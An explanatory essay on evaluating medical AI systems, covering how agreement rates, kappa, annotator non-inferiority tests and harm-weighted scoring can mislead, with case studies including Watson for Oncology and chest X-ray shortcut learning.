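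A person can also make the result worse by rejecting good advice. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors are likely to lower accuracy when they check an AI system that outperforms them. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay relies partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved results where people alone outperformed it, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame the fact that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to distrust algorithms, and that they lose skill by relying on them.

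One of the essay's authors runs a health-care AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) also points to the limits of such evidence. It accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that these tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. According to Owens, Whyte's answer is that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine.

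Training hospital staff to trust the model less could lead them to accept less bad advice but also to reject more good advice. Human decisions improve on the model's only if people are right more often than wrong when they disagree with it.

### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

One reply to these findings is that the experiments test a bad way of organising the work. In a blinded review, the reviewer decides before seeing the model's decision, so the model can't influence that first judgment. If the two decisions differ, the reviewer or a colleague looks at the case again.

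The best evidence for keeping a human decision on every case comes from breast screening. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Screening Mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) reports a study in which two radiologists and an AI system separately assessed the mammograms of 55,581 women. When any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. Two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, the AI alone 246, and one radiologist with the AI 261. The radiologist would therefore have found 15 cancers that the AI alone did not, without having to notice a mistake in the AI's answer.

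A radiologist can catch more cancers this way because a flag from either reader is enough to start a discussion. The gain is less certain when one person has to choose between their own answer and the model's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice, and asked some to record a provisional answer first. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which helped protect against the model's errors but also made them ignore some of its good advice.

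In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with conventional references alone or with an AI system as well. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own scored about 85%, and those who gave their own first scored about 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored about 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could also be due to chance. The trial supports giving clinicians an AI's opinion, but it provides no evidence that making them decide first improves the final answer.

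Others reply that reviewers need more time. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, showed people online an AI's predictions of how students would perform and asked them to make their own. People given longer to think were more likely to move away from the AI's prediction when it was wrong. The participants weren't experts, but the finding suggests that some automation bias comes from haste, which an employer can reduce by giving reviewers more time.

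Both remedies cost money. A Swedish screening programme can replace one of its two radiologists with AI, which halves the initial readings radiologists do, and still have a human read every image without seeing the AI's result. The invented clinic has only one pharmacist per request. At three minutes each, deciding all 1,000 requests before seeing the model's answers would take 50 hours, the same as before the clinic had a model. Resolving disagreements would take extra time. The extra spending would reduce errors, but the clinic would have to find savings elsewhere.

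## What agreement with experts proves

A clinic that can't pay for a pharmacist to review every request will want evidence before it lets a model decide some of them alone. It will most likely get an agreement rate, such as a 95% match with pharmacists' decisions. People who favor having the model copy the expert tend to see such a rate as strong evidence of safety. Those who would have it predict the outcome instead object that the rate doesn't reveal mistakes the experts share. Some arithmetic shows how far each side is right.

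### How accurate the model can be

Suppose a pharmacist and a model each decide whether to approve or refuse the same 1,000 requests, and someone later works out the right answer to each one. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and whenever they agree, either both are right or both are wrong.

The model agrees with the pharmacist at rate a, and the pharmacist's accuracy is c. The model and the pharmacist disagree on the remaining 1 − a of the requests, and the model's accuracy depends on who was right about those.

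- The model does worst if the pharmacist was right every time. It then makes all the pharmacist's mistakes plus one more for each disagreement, so its accuracy is c − (1 − a), which equals a + c − 1.
- The model does best if it was right in as many disagreements as possible. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy is c + (1 − a). But it can't correct more mistakes than the pharmacist made. If there are more disagreements than mistakes, the model can correct every mistake but must be wrong in the remaining disagreements, and its accuracy is 1 − (c − a).

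Both versions of the upper limit fit into one formula:

a + c − 1 ≤ model's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − c|

Suppose the model agrees with the pharmacist on 95% of the 1,000 requests, and the pharmacist is 90% accurate. The pharmacist is then wrong about 100 requests, and the two disagree on 50. If the pharmacist is right in all 50 disagreements, the model makes 150 mistakes and is 85% accurate. If the model is right in all 50, it makes 50 mistakes and is 95% accurate. So a model with 95% agreement could make anywhere from 50% fewer to 50% more mistakes than the pharmacist.

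The table gives the limits for the same pharmacist at other agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

As agreement rises above 90%, the range of possible accuracies for the model narrows toward the pharmacist's own accuracy. Very high agreement is therefore good evidence that the model is neither much worse nor much better than the pharmacist. A perfect model would agree with this pharmacist only 90% of the time. A clinic that bought the model with the highest agreement rate would reject the perfect model for one that agreed 95% of the time, even though that one might be right only 85% of the time. The same limits apply to the physician agreement rates in Utah's pilots of AI prescribing.

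The formula requires c, which the clinic usually doesn't know. But the clinic can find out whether the model or the pharmacist is more accurate by studying only their disagreements, since they score the same on every request where they agree. If the model is right in 20 of the 50 disagreements and the pharmacist in 30, the model is one percentage point less accurate across all 1,000 requests. To learn whether either is accurate enough, the clinic would also have to check some of the 950 requests on which they agreed.

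### Agreement when most cases pass

A pharmacist who refuses 5% of requests will agree 95% of the time with a model that approves everything. Cohen's kappa, the unweighted version of the measure in the liver-biopsy study, corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the agreement rate and e is the agreement we would expect by chance, if both readers had refused as many cases as they did but picked them at random. A kappa of 0.6 means that the two achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

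Krause and colleagues' study of retinal photographs has suitable data. Their algorithm checked images for signs of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, as well as for retinopathy. The table compares its decisions with the consensus of three retina specialists.

| | Specialists refer | Specialists don't refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm refers | 75 | 97 | 172 |
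| Algorithm doesn't refer | 4 | 1,637 | 1,641 |
| Total | 79 | 1,734 | 1,813 |

They agreed on 75 + 1,637 = 1,712 of the 1,813 images, or 94.4%. By chance, both would refer 172/1,813 × 79/1,813 = 0.4% of images, and neither would refer 1,641/1,813 × 1,734/1,813 = 86.6%. Chance agreement, e, is therefore 87.0%, and kappa is (94.4 − 87.0) / (100 − 87.0) = 0.57.

An algorithm that never referred anyone would have agreed with the specialists on 1,734 images (95.6%), a higher rate than the real algorithm's. But it would have missed all 79 cases, and its kappa would have been zero.

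A similar agreement rate can mean much more in another task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports on a language model that classifies an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery. The model agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, slightly less often than the eye algorithm agreed with the specialists, but its kappa was 0.85. Those two figures imply that chance would have produced agreement on just over half of the answers.

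Kappa has a weakness too, because a missed case lowers it as much as a needless referral does. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade nearly the same images. Their majority vote agreed with the specialists 98.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, well above the algorithm's. But it missed 13 of 78 cases of macular oedema, while the algorithm missed 4 of 79. The researchers had set the algorithm to refer readily, so nearly all its disagreements with the specialists were needless referrals. A screening programme that ranked the two by kappa would choose the ophthalmologists, even though they missed about three times as many cases.

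### Comparing the model with a second reviewer

How impressive 95% agreement is also depends on how often two reviewers agree with each other. Suppose two pharmacists agree on 93% of requests, and the model agrees with each of them on 93%. If the clinic replaced one pharmacist with the model, its decisions would be about as consistent as before, and in that sense the model is interchangeable with a reviewer. Matching the agreement rate between reviewers is a more meaningful standard than a round number such as 95%, but it doesn't show whether the pharmacists or the model are right.

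The result depends heavily on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose two pharmacists each decide 90% of requests correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of requests and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. A perfect model would agree with each of them on 90% and easily pass the comparison.

Now suppose the same two pharmacists agree on 95% of requests, perhaps because they trained at the same school. They disagree on 5%, so each is wrong alone on about 2.5% and both are wrong on another 7.5%, which is three-quarters of each pharmacist's mistakes. The perfect model still agrees with each of them 90% of the time. That is now less often than they agree with each other, so the perfect model fails, while a model that had learned their common mistakes would pass.

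### How the test's design changes the figure

The choice of expert answers used for comparison matters a good deal. Krause and colleagues scored three versions of their retinopathy algorithm against the majority vote of three specialists before they discussed the images, and against the consensus the same specialists reached afterwards. The score is the chance that the algorithm rates a random image with moderate or worse disease above a random image without it.

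| Reference standard | Original algorithm | Original with sharper images | Final algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The original algorithm scored higher against the majority vote than against the consensus, so the majority vote made later improvements look smaller. The difference was larger for detecting mild or worse disease, where sharper images raised the algorithm's score by less than 0.01 against the majority vote but by 0.032 against the consensus, from 0.952 to 0.984.

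The likely reason is that mild retinopathy can consist of a few tiny bulges in the blood vessels, each of which might fill one pixel in the original images and about seven in the sharper ones. The majority vote had recorded no disease in 58 of the 125 images that the specialists later agreed showed mild retinopathy. An algorithm that found the bulges in those 58 images would have been marked wrong when scored against the majority vote.

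Testing against a single doctor could have distorted the result even more. The final algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 92% for moderate or worse disease when measured against the consensus. The three ophthalmologists, who took no part in the consensus, each had a sensitivity of about 75%. If one of them had set the reference standard, many of the algorithm's correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

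However, a panel's consensus may differ from ordinary practice. The specialists refined the grade definitions as they talked, and later said they had worked more precisely than they would in everyday practice. A hospital would learn less from a model's agreement with such a panel if it wanted the model to decide as its own doctors do than if it wanted the model to find disease.

Agreement also depends on whether reviewers see the model's answer first. Suppose the pharmacist, working alone, would disagree with the model about 10 requests in 100. If the pharmacist sees the model's decisions first and goes along with five of those 10, agreement rises from 90% to 95%, though the model hasn't changed. Some of the five may be mistakes the pharmacist would have made alone, but others probably reflect automation bias, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. A blinded review, in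 which the pharmacist decides without seeing the model's answer, avoids this problem.

Developers can also raise the agreement rate by having a panel review only the disagreements. In the earlier example, the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the model agrees with the pharmacist on 950 of 1,000 requests. If a panel reviews the other 50 and sides with the model on 20, the developer can add those 20 to the 950 and report 97% agreement. This review could only raise the figure or leave it at 95%, because the panel didn't recheck the 950.

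If the panel was right, 20 of the pharmacist's 100 mistakes were in the disagreements, so the other 80 were among the 950 requests that the pharmacist and the model decided the same way. The model therefore made those 80 mistakes as well as the 30 that the panel found, and its true accuracy is 89%. A random sample of 50 agreed requests would have contained about four of the shared mistakes, enough for the developer to notice a problem.

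In the study by Krause and colleagues, the three panel members discussed only the images on which they had initially disagreed, so any mistake that all three made at the start stayed in the consensus. But the algorithm's grades didn't affect which images they discussed, so this procedure didn't favour the algorithm in the same way.

### Setting a margin

Some researchers compare a model with reviewers, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the two are equally good. This is weak evidence, because a small study will rarely detect even a large difference. A non-inferiority test instead starts from the assumption that the model is worse than the reviewers by at least some margin, and the model passes only if the data make this implausible.

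Suppose the clinic will accept a model whose agreement rate with pharmacists is up to three percentage points below that of a second pharmacist. In a large test, the model scores one point lower, with a plausible range from 2.5 points lower to 0.5 points higher. It passes because the whole range is within the three-point limit. In a smaller test, the model again scores one point lower, but the range runs from five points lower to three points higher. It fails because part of the range is beyond the limit, and the clinic needs to test more cases.

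The margin is how much worse a model can be and still pass. If a supplier tests each new version only against the previous one, with a margin of three points, four updates could lower agreement by almost 12 points without any version failing. Passing also shows only that the model is not much worse on whatever the test measured. The MASAI trial of breast screening applied its margin to cancers found after a clear screening result, so its finding is about missed disease. A test that applies its margin to agreement shows only that the model matches the reviewers about as well as they match one another.

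### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out a non-inferiority test for deciding whether a language model can replace annotators, the people who label data for research. It needs at least three annotators and usually between 50 and 100 cases. Applied to three pharmacists at the clinic, it would work as follows:

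1. The three pharmacists and the model all decide the same requests.
2. The tester sets one pharmacist aside. For each request, the tester works out what share of the remaining pharmacists made the same decision as the model, and what share made the same decision as the pharmacist set aside.
3. The tester counts how often the model matched the others at least as well as that pharmacist did, and how often the pharmacist matched them at least as well as the model did. A tie counts for both.
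4. A statistical test checks whether the model's figure is higher than the pharmacist's figure minus a margin, ε. If so, the model wins against that pharmacist.
5. The tester repeats this for each pharmacist, with a correction for the extra chance of a lucky win when running several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half the pharmacists.

Suppose the model and the first pharmacist are each compared with the other two pharmacists on 100 requests. The model matches the other two better on six requests, the first pharmacist matches them better on ten, and they tie on 84. The model therefore does at least as well as the first pharmacist on 90% of requests, and the first pharmacist does at least as well as the model on 94%. The model wins if the margin is 20 percentage points but not if it is 10, because 100 requests are too few to rule out a true gap of 10 points.

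Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points when the annotators are experts, 15 when they are trained workers and 10 when they are untrained workers recruited online. The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money and they are more reliable to begin with. This may be sensible for research data, but in high-stakes review organisations often pay for experts precisely because mistakes can do serious harm. At the 20-point margin, a model could match the other pharmacists less well than each pharmacist did on 12 requests in 100, match them better on none, and still pass. The researchers say that the choice of margin can also take into account how harmful mistakes would be, and that high-stakes fields can require a model to win against more than half the annotators.

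They also prove that when annotators choose between categories, a model gets a perfect score only if it always predicts their majority vote, including any mistake that most of them make.

The researchers tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting, but a model that passed on a whole dataset could still fail on part of it. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when asked about colour but struggled to judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border.

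A model can also pass the test by giving the most common answer. In one dataset, experts rated summaries for consistency with the original articles and gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, passed on this criterion because its ratings were similarly lopsided. Across all four criteria, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare answers more weight in such cases, and a clinic that refuses 5% of requests would need to do so.

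The original test needs the same reviewers to decide every case, so most organisations couldn't run it on their archives. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human decisions on each case, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement within the group changes. By default, the model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than a tenth. Across 18 models, some released in 2026, and 20 datasets, the models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each pairing.

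One of those datasets, a collection of everyday photographs, came with known answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed were accurate. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that agreement with people indicates accuracy when people are usually right. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that the model and the humans both make.

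### Language models as judges in Rwanda

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models could check medical advice in place of clinicians. Community health workers in Rwanda had written questions they might send to a clinician, and several AI systems and local clinicians had answered them. Six Rwandan clinicians then rated the answers to 524 of the questions on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 and discussed any difference of more than one point. The researchers gave the same task to five language models.

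Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the five models, matching the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. A weighted average of several models matched them on five. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight.

"Matched" here means that the model's average score was very probably within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. This is a weak test of whether a model can replace a reviewer, because a model that rated a dangerous answer 5 and a good one 1 would have the same average as a clinician who gave the opposite scores. Agreement on individual answers was poor. The average kappa was 0.22 between a model and a clinician and 0.32 between two clinicians. The models agreed with one another more than the clinicians did, with an average kappa of 0.53.

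The models' agreement with one another didn't make them right. Almost every model gave almost every answer full marks for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers. A developer who checked one model against another would have found nearly perfect agreement on this criterion and concluded there was no problem.

But the clinicians weren't a perfect standard either. They were more likely to give high ratings to answers written by other clinicians, which Williams and colleagues treat as a bias, and a model would have to copy this preference to match the clinicians fully. Some of the models had a different bias, toward longer answers. Gemini's odds of giving a higher rating more than tripled with each standard deviation increase in an answer's length, while the clinicians' odds rose by only a fifth. Williams and colleagues accept that a model might sometimes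 disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth, and that their study can't show when this is the case.

The researchers used 2025 models and one simple prompt, so newer models with more information about Rwandan practice might do better. The type of question also seems to matter. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's HealthBench study found that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 of its criteria. In that study, clinicians had already put much of the expert judgment into specific requirements for each case, and the model only had to decide whether an answer met them. That was easier than the task in Rwanda, where the model had to work out what a good answer should contain.

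Cost is a strong reason to keep trying to automate expert review. A clinician's rating of one answer cost about $9.17, compared with about 12 cents for a rating from the most expensive model.

### How many clean cases are enough

The two annotator tests often need only about 100 cases, because they compare how the model and the humans do on average. That is far too few to rule out rare but serious errors. If a model makes such an error in a share p of cases, a random sample of n cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing none. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence when the sample contains no such errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

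A test of 300 cases with no serious errors is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, or ten serious errors in the clinic's 1,000 requests. If the test had only 100 cases, the rate could be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

The rule applies only to cases in which the error was possible. The model can make a false approval only on a request that the clinic should refuse, and a test of 300 requests would contain about 15 of those. If the model stopped all 15, it could still be missing up to about 18% of bad requests. To show that the model misses fewer than 1%, the clinic would need to see it stop about 300 bad requests in a row, which means testing about 6,000 requests in all. The clinic could test fewer by deliberately collecting bad requests, as long as they resembled the bad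 requests it normally receives.

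## How a model's errors differ from a reviewer's

Even if a large enough test shows that the clinic's model and pharmacist are wrong equally often, one could still be much more dangerous. An error rate doesn't show which patients the mistakes affect or how badly.

Some of the model's errors will be inherited from the experts it copies. If the clinic's pharmacists follow a dosing rule that newer research has overturned, the model will follow it too. Copying an expert removes noise, but it keeps these inherited errors. It can also add errors that the experts would not have made, which come from the way the model learned or works.

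### Watson for Oncology and one hospital's preferences

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as a program that recommends cancer treatments for individual patients. A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York decided what Watson should recommend for each kind of patient. Watson searched the medical literature only for background to support recommendations the doctors had already chosen. The doctors later trained it on real cases, but not on whether those patients lived or died, so its training target was the experts' decisions rather than patient outcomes.

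The doctors' preferences mattered most where evidence was thin. STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists decide what Watson should advise when bladder cancer persists through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of them said that not every decision has a randomised trial behind it, but they had to choose anyway. Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that sharing it helps doctors who rarely see a particular cancer. An IBM executive told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias. STAT replied that Watson for Oncology didn't work that way, and IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

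Watson's recommendations could also reflect outdated standards. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, told STAT that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation. Updating Watson took longer because staff had to add new literature and new cases.

Hospitals tested Watson mainly by its concordance, the rate at which it agreed with their own doctors. Often these doctors sat on a tumour board, a group of specialists who plan each patient's treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites concordance with an Indian tumour board of 93% for breast cancer, 96.4% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer. In a Chinese review the rate for breast cancer was 79%, and the main reason for disagreement was what patients or hospitals could afford. A Danish hospital found a rate of about 33% and decided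 not to buy the system. Much of the variation may reflect how similar local doctors' practice is to that of doctors in New York.

The way researchers counted matches weakened the test further. Watson sorted treatments into three groups, which were recommended, for consideration and not recommended. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either of the first two groups. Watson could therefore list a dangerous treatment beside the doctors' choice and still be counted as matching.

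In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slides describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson, which IBM's medical specialists and customers had found. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented the slides in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* adds that the slides attributed the errors to poor training, which used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data and relied on a few specialists' recommendations. IBM had insisted that Watson's advice drew on real patients' data.

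Fortune (2018) reported that the advice from IBM's Watson had harmed no patients. It also quoted IBM's reply that the account was "not an accurate or timely representation" and that Watson could by then help with 13 cancers. IBM had earlier told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering validated the system before other hospitals used it. Those specialists were colleagues of the people who had supplied Watson's answers.

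"Multiple examples" doesn't show how common the unsafe advice was. But the concordance studies could not have ruled out such advice, because a system can match a tumour board on 93% of patients and still give dangerous advice on some of the other 7%.

### Shortcuts, unfamiliar cases and invented facts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't a reason for it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut in a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect conditions including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be fatal if untreated. Doctors usually treat it with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one. A radiologist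 who reviewed the model's mistakes found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, so the model seems to have learned partly to detect the drain.

The model scored 0.87 at ranking images with a collapsed lung above images without one, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain need the diagnosis most. A radiologist knows what a drain is for and would be unlikely to depend on it as the model did.

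Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, which means that a good average result hides failure in a subgroup that nobody has labelled. The clinic's model stopped 40 of the 50 bad requests, so its sensitivity is 80% regardless of which patients the ten misses affect. If the misses are spread evenly, every patient with a bad request has about an 80% chance of being protected. If the ten misses are all of the bad requests from patients with kidney disease, the model protects none of those patients.

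The same researchers found a milder example in a model that detects hip fractures. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but roughly a third of those the model missed. It found 99.6% of severely displaced fractures, which a doctor could probably have seen without help.

Testers can label the important subgroups in advance only if they know what these are. An expert can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains. An algorithm can also group similar images so that testers can compare the groups' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the group with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same technique failed to separate the subgroups.

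More recent papers describe the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to patients don't always match the categories developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that checking recorded categories can't reveal a failure caused by an image property that no one recorded. A model that a hospital finds equally accurate for men and women, and for old and young, may therefore still fail for some group of patients.

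Models also make more errors on cases unlike those in their training data. For example, the mammogram software that Google's researchers paired with CoDoC was less accurate at an American screening centre whose cases were not in its training data.

Language models can also invent facts. Cortico (2026), which sells software to clinics, cites a report by Ontario's Auditor General on 20 AI scribes, programs that write a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. According to Cortico, 45% of them invented treatment plans or physical findings. If a scribe recorded a normal kidney test that never took place, the clinic's renewal model could approve a request because of it. The pharmacist could make the same mistake, but might phone the patient and learn that there was no test.

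### Whether both fail on the same cases

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of whether two deciders make mistakes on the same cases. They call it error consistency, and like Cohen's kappa it subtracts the overlap we would expect by chance:

c_obs = (cases both get right + cases both get wrong) / all cases

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

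Here p₁ and p₂ are the two deciders' accuracies. The expected overlap now depends on how often each is right, not how often each refuses. A κ of 0 means their mistakes coincide as often as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same cases.

Suppose the pharmacist and the model are each right about 900 of 1,000 requests. The expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The table shows how κ depends on the number of requests both get wrong.

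| Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the pharmacist wrong | Both right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 0.820 | 0 |
| 16 | 84 | 84 | 816 | 0.832 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 840 | 0.880 | 0.33 |
| 74 | 26 | 26 | 874 | 0.948 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1 | 1 |

The three middle rows correspond to values that Geirhos and colleagues measured using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, and image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but only about 0.07 between a person and a standard network. It was 0.71 between that network and one designed to resemble the primate visual system, so the two networks made largely the same mistakes, and these mostly differed from people's.

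If the clinic's model and pharmacist had a κ of 0.07, replacing the pharmacist with the model would leave the number of mistakes at 100, but 84 of them would be on requests the pharmacist would have decided correctly. Doctors and nurses may have learned to watch for the pharmacist's usual mistakes but would have no experience with the model's. But a pharmacist who checked the model's decisions independently could catch up to 84 of its 100 mistakes. With a κ of 0.71, the pharmacist could catch at most 26.

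For a yes-or-no decision, c_obs is the agreement rate. If the model and the pharmacist are each 90% accurate and agree on 95% of requests, κ is 0.72. Raising agreement further therefore makes the model's mistakes more familiar, but it also makes the same pharmacist less able to check the model.

The figures may not hold for a current model that reviews prescriptions, because the networks date from 2020 or earlier, the pictures were deliberately odd, and the people weren't doing expert work. But the language models in the Rwandan study also agreed with one another more than the clinicians did.

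### One mistake at every site

A pharmacist who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together endangers only their own patients. In a hypothetical group of 100 clinics, each has one pharmacist and gets ten requests a year for the combination. If five of the pharmacists hold the wrong belief, 50 patients a year get both drugs. If all 100 clinics instead use one model that makes the same mistake, 1,000 patients a year get them.

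This can happen even if the model is no worse on average. If it had a 5% chance of this blind spot, the expected number of injured patients would also be 50, but there would be a 95% chance that no one was injured and a 5% chance that 1,000 people were. Society may reasonably dislike this arrangement, because a thousand injuries in one year could overwhelm hospitals that could cope with 50.

A shared mistake may also be harder to notice. If 95 pharmacists refuse a combination and five approve it, a patient who changes clinics may get a different answer and ask why. That disagreement doesn't arise when every clinic gives the same answer. But once someone finds the mistake, the developer can correct it everywhere with one update, whereas someone would have to find and retrain each of the five pharmacists.

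Watson could spread one group's preferences to many hospitals. In 2018, IBM said 230 hospitals were using it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

A language model may not repeat its mistakes exactly, however. Researchers led by a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions, some of them unsafe, and repeated each one in groups of ten runs. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports that in 80.4% of the groups, the model gave the same type of response every time. In some of the others, it switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. A model like this could approve a bad renewal one day and stop the same request the next. This inconsistency would spare some patients from the error,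 but it would also bring back some of the noise that copying experts is meant to remove. It also means that one correct answer in a test is weak evidence that the model will answer correctly again.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Two equally accurate systems can differ greatly in the harm they cause. Suppose the clinic decides that a false approval is as bad as 50 false refusals, because one can put a patient in hospital and the other usually means a few days' wait. The table shows the total points for five ways of deciding the 1,000 requests, with 50 points for each false approval and one for each false refusal.

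| System | False approvals | False refusals | Accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's model | 10 | 38 | 95.2% | 538 |
| A model with the opposite pattern | 38 | 10 | 95.2% | 1,910 |
| The clinic's model, set to stop more requests | 5 | 95 | 90.0% | 345 |
| Approve everything | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 2,500 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 950 | 5.0% | 950 |

The first two models are equally accurate, but the second does about three and a half times as much harm. It also does twice as much harm as a policy of stopping every request, even though that policy is right only 5% of the time. Setting the clinic's model to stop more requests makes it less accurate but reduces the harm by over a third.

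These rankings depend on the weight. The stricter setting prevents five false approvals and causes 57 extra false refusals, so it is better only if a false approval is at least 11.4 times as bad as a false refusal. Some patients whose renewal is late will also become seriously ill, so a clinic that serves many people on heart medication or insulin might choose a weight much lower than 50.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) weights errors in medical advice by severity. The expanded 2026 version has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). A system can fail by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one. Mild, moderate and severe errors count for 1, 8 and 24 points,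 respectively, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. An earlier version of the study gave the highest rate as 22.2%, a figure that ICT Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) and others have repeated.

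More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The equivalent for a reviewer model is a false approval, where it fails to raise a problem. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one, so a doctor who trusts the system has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

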